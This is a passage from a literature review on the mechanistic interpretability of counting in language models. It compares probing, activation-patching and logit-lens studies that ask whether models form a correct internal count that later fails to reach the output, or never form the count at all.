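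So a count can be present at every token even when attention computes it afresh each time. Here the count is not computed entirely afresh, because heads in the second layer also use estimates that the first layer made at earlier tokens. It is also approximate, with a typical error of about five characters, whereas counting the fruit in a list requires an exact number. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* describes something similar for sentence length, where heads at each new token attend to the word in the instruction that names the unit of length.

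This weakens part of the case for a running count. When CountScope reads 1, 2 and 3 from successive apples, the model may have added one to the previous apple's number each time, or it may have recounted from the start at each apple. The continued counts are better evidence of a running count, because a number transplanted into one item should affect the next item less if the model recounts from the start. In Qwen2.5 7B, larger counts became readable in later layers, which also fits a running count but could equally mean that larger counts need more layers to become sharp, as the character count does in Haiku.

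### What divides the two views

Much of the disagreement could come from the prompts.

| | Hasani and colleagues | Shan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Up to nine adjacent fruit names | Up to ten records in about 10,000 tokens |
| Between items | Usually a comma | Unrelated essay text |
| Question | Before or after the list | Instruction before the passage, question after it |
| Count at the items | Nearly perfect for repeated items; reliable up to the third in mixed lists | Right for 46% and 40% of records |
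| Changing the last item's state | Often moved the answer | Did not reliably move the answer |

The question's position is the least likely explanation. Evidence for a running count is strongest when the question comes first, and the prompts with scattered records did begin with an instruction to count. Removing that instruction also barely changed the average states at the records, so the model seems to represent their order even without it.

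Distance and separators are more plausible explanations. To relay a count, the model has to link each item to the one before it, which is much easier across a comma than across hundreds of words of essay. Commas may also help directly, since the count was clearest at the commas in mixed lists. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, found a related effect in Gemma 7B. As a string of ones grew longer, adding another digit changed the model's final state less and less, but in a copying task, commas after every third digit kept the states distinct. The two groups also used different models and different ways of decoding the count, so even this explanation is a guess until someone varies one factor at a time.

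A researcher could use one set of prompts to distinguish between the accounts by blocking particular attention links. The table gives the expected answers for a list of five fruits. The start token stays available throughout, and each comma belongs to the item before it.

| Attention links left open | Count relayed from item to item | Count made afresh at each item | Count gathered only at the answer |
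|---|---|---|---|
| The answer position can attend only to the last item | five | five | one |
| No item can attend to earlier items | one | one | five |
| Each item can attend only to the item just before it | five | two | five |

Each account predicts a different column. Real results would be less clear, because blocking attention can damage a model in other ways and a model may use more than one method. The researcher would need to block the same number of unrelated links as a control, and also block any indirect route through the words between items. Neither group appears to have run all three tests. Repeating them with filler text between the fruits, with the question moved, and with the commas removed would show which of these changes, if any, makes a model switch methods.

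## Whether a wrong answer means the count is missing

Suppose a model reads a list of eleven words and answers "12". It may never have formed a count of eleven, or it may have encoded eleven in an internal state that a later step failed to turn into the right token. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, draw the same distinction when they ask why step-by-step reasoning helps models count. Reasoning could construct a count that direct answers lack, or it could help the model output a count it already has. Most of the 2026 studies support the view that the count exists but fails to reach the output.

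### Different models, different wrong numbers

Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven models the same 1,300 prompts. Each prompt contained a bracketed, space-separated list of 3 to 15 items and asked for the number of items as a single integer. For each length, the team drew 20 lists from each of five kinds of material: common English words, rare English words, foreign words in one language, foreign words in mixed scripts, and random strings.

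All seven models counted at least 19 of the 20 lists of three common words correctly. The errors came with longer lists, and they differed between models. Qwen2.5 32B counted all 20 lists of ten common words correctly but only one of the 20 lists of eleven, usually answering "12". It got 15 of 20 right at twelve words and none at fifteen, where it often answered "14".

The team trained a linear probe on each model's last-layer state at the answer position, using 520 lists of common words, to see whether the right number was still present in that state. The last two columns of the table cover only the lists the model got wrong.

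| Model | Right answers | Typical error | Probe finds the true count | Probe finds the model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58% | Nearby even number for an odd length | 89% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | Nearby even number for an odd length | 85% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% | Usually too high | 86% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 40% | Nearby even number for an odd length | 93% | 40% |
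| Gemma 2 27B | 39% | Nearby even number for an odd length | 90% | 67% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | A few favourites, such as 8, 9 and 11 | 95% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | Too low | 96% | 76% |

A probe trained on shuffled labels was right only about 7% of the time, so the method's flexibility doesn't explain the high scores. The true count was also easier to read than the number the model went on to give, which would be hard to explain if the model had simply miscounted.

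Part of that difference may come from the probe's position. Qwen writes "12" as "1" followed by "2", so it chooses the wrong digit one token after the position the probe reads. When the team supplied the "1" and applied the logit lens to the next digit, the right digit scored higher than the wrong one in the middle layers but lower in the late layers. Nanda's sentence has a one-token answer, so the model has no second token to choose.

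The team also tested whether the way text splits into tokens causes the errors. Random strings took about four times as many tokens per item as common words, yet all seven models counted the strings more accurately. In lists where one item was a two-word phrase such as "new york", Qwen2.5 32B usually counted the phrase as one item when the number of items was even. To count a list containing "dragon fruit" correctly, it would need to treat that phrase the same way.

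### What a probe might read instead

Text length could again be mistaken for a count, because most common words are single tokens and a list of eleven common words is about eleven tokens long.

The problem is more serious in Venkatesh's study, whose probe for repeated words used 13 prompts, one for each length from 3 to 15. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probe predicted the count with an *R*² above 0.99 from the first layer onwards. But the number of repetitions rises exactly with the length of the prompt, so the probe could have been measuring length instead.

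Venkatesh also found that Qwen2.5 3B correctly counted ten repetitions of "apple" but still answered "10" when the fifth word was "banana" and the question asked only about apples. A model that estimated the length of the list would make the same mistake. Venkatesh prefers the explanation that the model detects the banana but fails to use that information, because the banana received two to four times as much attention as a typical apple in 10 of the model's 36 layers.

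Ait Hou and colleagues' probe also failed outside its training range. When they trained it on lists of 3 to 10 words and tested it on lists of 11 to 15, it predicted about 10 on average and was never right. When they left only one length between 11 and 14 out of the training data, it predicted that length correctly more than 70% of the time. The states therefore put neighbouring counts in order, but they don't contain a single "number of items" direction that continues indefinitely.

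Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, separated count from length by using passages about animals in which the number of cats, the number of other animals, the length of the passage and the spacing of the cats varied independently. Each passage was followed by a question such as "How many cats are in the passage?" Probes on Qwen3-8B reached an *R*² of 0.997, compared with roughly zero for shuffled labels.

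However, the score was already 0.977 at layer 0, the earliest layer tested. These probes read an average of the states at the animals being counted, so the experimenter had already located the animals. A count that is readable this early may reflect little more than how often a word occurs, which the regression then converts into a number.

The best answer to the length objection comes from Dai and Fan, who placed target symbols among distractors and probed six open models. They could read the number of targets and the total sequence length along nearly perpendicular directions, so these models represent the two separately. But only three of the six models stated the exact count less often than the probe recovered it. Another good test would be to apply a probe trained on common words to lists with more tokens per item. Ait Hou and colleagues describe such a test for Qwen2.5 32B, but their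 results include no figures for it.

Dai and Fan also tested whether the models use the count that the probe reads. They shifted the state at the final token along the probe's direction, and the answer almost never changed in any of the six models. When they replaced the whole final-layer state with one from a prompt with a different count, the first token of the answer changed to match that prompt's count. It still changed when they restored the original value along the probe's direction. At that position, the probe therefore reads a different part of the state from the one that produces the answer. The readable count could be disconnected from the output, or it could be a by-product that the model never uses to answer.

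### Late layers that change the number

If a late component blocks a correct count, removing it should reveal the right answer. Venkatesh tried this on lists of one repeated word, separated only by spaces. For ten copies of "apple", Llama 3.2 1B always output "8" and Llama 3.2 3B always output "14". Using the logit lens, Venkatesh traced each answer to a late MLP, in layer 14 of 16 in the smaller model and layer 26 of 28 in the larger one.

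Results from the smaller model give little support to the idea that a correct count exists but is blocked. With the MLP's output set to zero, the model still answered "8" for ten words, and its answer for twelve words changed from "8" to "16". Just before the MLP, the top number in the logit lens was "12" for every list of 8 to 15 words, so the lens showed no correct count for the MLP to overwrite.

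The evidence from the larger model is stronger. When Venkatesh replaced the MLP's output with its average output on lists of different words, the answers were within one of the true count at all six lengths tested, and three were exactly right. Separating the ten words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars also restored the right answer. Since this failure depends on unbroken repetition, it is unlikely to affect a list like Nanda's.

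Ait Hou and colleagues tried a similar repair on lists of different words, multiplying the output of one late MLP by −0.5. They chose the layer using half of each model's errors on lists of 11, 13 and 15 words and tested the change on the other half. It corrected 20% of the errors in Qwen2.5 32B and 25% in Qwen2.5 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, although Gemma makes the same odd-to-even mistake. It also made correct answers wrong, spoiling 182 of Qwen2.5 32B's answers while correcting 84. The change seems to have made the model favour different numbers rather than uncovered a correct count, because reversing the output of an MLP that was only blocking the count should have helped overall.

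Letter counting shows a similar pattern. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, models did little better than chance when asked how many times a letter occurs in a word. Yet probes at the word's last token recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time, even for words the probes had not been trained on. The last layers then shifted probability towards wrong answers. But in Qwen2.5 3B, the count was already harder to read at the answer position than at the word, so some of the information was lost between the two positions.

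### Count directions and digit tokens

Garcia locates the failure in the unembedding, which has one row of numbers for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the model's final state. If the count lies along a direction perpendicular to the rows for "1" to "9", changing the count does not change those digits' scores. Garcia found that the cosine between the count direction and the digit rows was at most 0.032 in absolute value at every layer. Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues also report in *The Unembedding Bottleneck* that count directions are perpendicular to the digit tokens, and they tested a correction on six models.

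On its own, this is weak evidence, because almost any two directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. For random directions in *d* dimensions, the average absolute cosine is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

which is 0.012 for the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3-8B. Garcia's average for the count was 0.016. A more useful comparison is with information that the model is about to output. A probe for the model's next token had a cosine of 0.115 with the output rows, compared with 0.035 for the count probe in the same test, so the count does seem less closely tied to the output.

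Still, a count in a middle layer doesn't have to align with the digit rows, because later layers can convert it into another form. Garcia also found an equally low cosine, 0.015, on a set of prose prompts that Qwen3-8B answered correctly 88.7% of the time. If the directions are just as badly aligned when the model succeeds, misalignment alone cannot explain its failures.

Garcia then tried to repair the readout by retraining only the nine digit rows. Accuracy on the passages rose from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model could choose only among digits, but the repaired model's accuracy was 0% when it could write freely. The nine retrained rows amount to a new linear classifier on the final state, so retraining them is close to running a second probe.

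Training a small set of additions to the attention weights worked much better, reaching 83.1% accuracy in free generation on a mixture of counting and addition. These additions change how information moves between positions, well before the unembedding, and training them may have improved the counting itself.

The answer format also partly explains the low starting accuracy. On all 600 test prompts, the highest-scoring token was a non-digit, such as a space or a line break.

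### Lists that outrun the count

The evidence that the count is missing is strongest for long lists. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, the first version of their study, Dai and Fan concluded that models have a limited stock of count-like states and compared this to counting on fingers. Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 identical items and soon began to give answers such as "60" and "100". The linear signal for the count disappeared at the same point. In 40 trials on lists too long for the model to count, the researchers moved the state to where it should have been if the count had continued, but this did not reliably restore the right answer.

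Their later version, which covers 205 models, softens that conclusion. Every model with a measurable limit lost count, at a median of 50 items and at most 627. In five of six open models, the reading from the earliest layer tested kept rising with the true count just past the limit, but at 30% to 50% of its earlier rate. In the last layer, the reading fell as the count rose. Dai and Fan now describe the count as readable but not delivered, though no state they probed gave more than a rough magnitude beyond the limit.

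Some wrong answers preserve part of the correct count. Of 47 errors that Gemini 3.7 Flash made past its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low, so the last two digits were still right.

The two positions may therefore apply to different lists. When a model miscounts a list of up to fifteen words, probes usually recover the exact count, but not when it miscounts a sequence longer than its limit. A shortage of layers could also explain the errors on these longer sequences.

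### Writing out the items first

Ait Hou and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B to list the items before giving the total. This raised their accuracy to between 97% and 100% for lists of 10 to 15 words. Ait Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can count and that their direct answers are biased. But the total could also come from the written list, as it did with Shan and colleagues' scattered records, so the result is compatible with both positions.

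Xue and colleagues tested this more directly. They showed seven models one letter per conversational turn, usually 40 letters, and then asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. When the models answered directly, their accuracy was close to chance, and the last few letters influenced their answers far more than the rest. When they reasoned first, every letter had nearly the same influence. In the reasoning the team examined, models went back through the letters, wrote down partial counts, and attended to those counts when giving the final answer. Models also reasoned at greater length when the sequence was longer.

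The last letters strongly influenced the direct answers, which is a good reason to think that those answers did not come from a complete count. A total does not record which letters came last, so a faulty readout of the total alone could not favour them. A complete count could still have existed elsewhere in the model, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out because they did not probe the models' internal states.

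Reasoning is much less useful when the items are identical. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with and without reasoning and found a median change of zero in how far they could count, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. A model can write down "apple, pear, orange" and find its place again, but it can't mark its place in a row of identical symbols. This fits the construction hypothesis better, because if reasoning only improved access to a finished count, it should matter less whether the items are identical.

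### Tests in short prose

Two of these studies also tried prompts closer to ordinary text and got very different results. Ait Hou and colleagues put their lists into a paragraph about a warehouse inventory. Gemma was still 23 percentage points more accurate on even lengths than on odd ones. Qwen got only 13% of the even lengths right, far below its accuracy on even-length bracketed lists, and almost none of the odd ones. The team reports no probe results for these paragraphs, so it is unclear whether the count was missing or was present but failed to reach the output.

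Garcia's prose set had 540 prompts with counts from 1 to 9. They covered eight kinds of object, including dogs, fruits and tools, in eight formats such as a story, a recipe and a news item. One began "In the park, I saw" and ended with a question about how many dogs the narrator had seen. Qwen3-8B scored 88.7% on this set. Replacing its answers with the probe's readings raised accuracy to 96.3%, so the probe must have read the right number in at least two-thirds of the model's errors.

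The count directions in these prompts had little in common with those in Garcia's artificial passages (average cosine 0.114). Digit rows retrained on prose did not help with the artificial passages either, where accuracy fell from 20.7% to 18.0%. A count direction found in bracketed lists may therefore not be the one a model uses in a sentence. Both sets of prose prompts also ask for a total, whereas Nanda's sentence does not.
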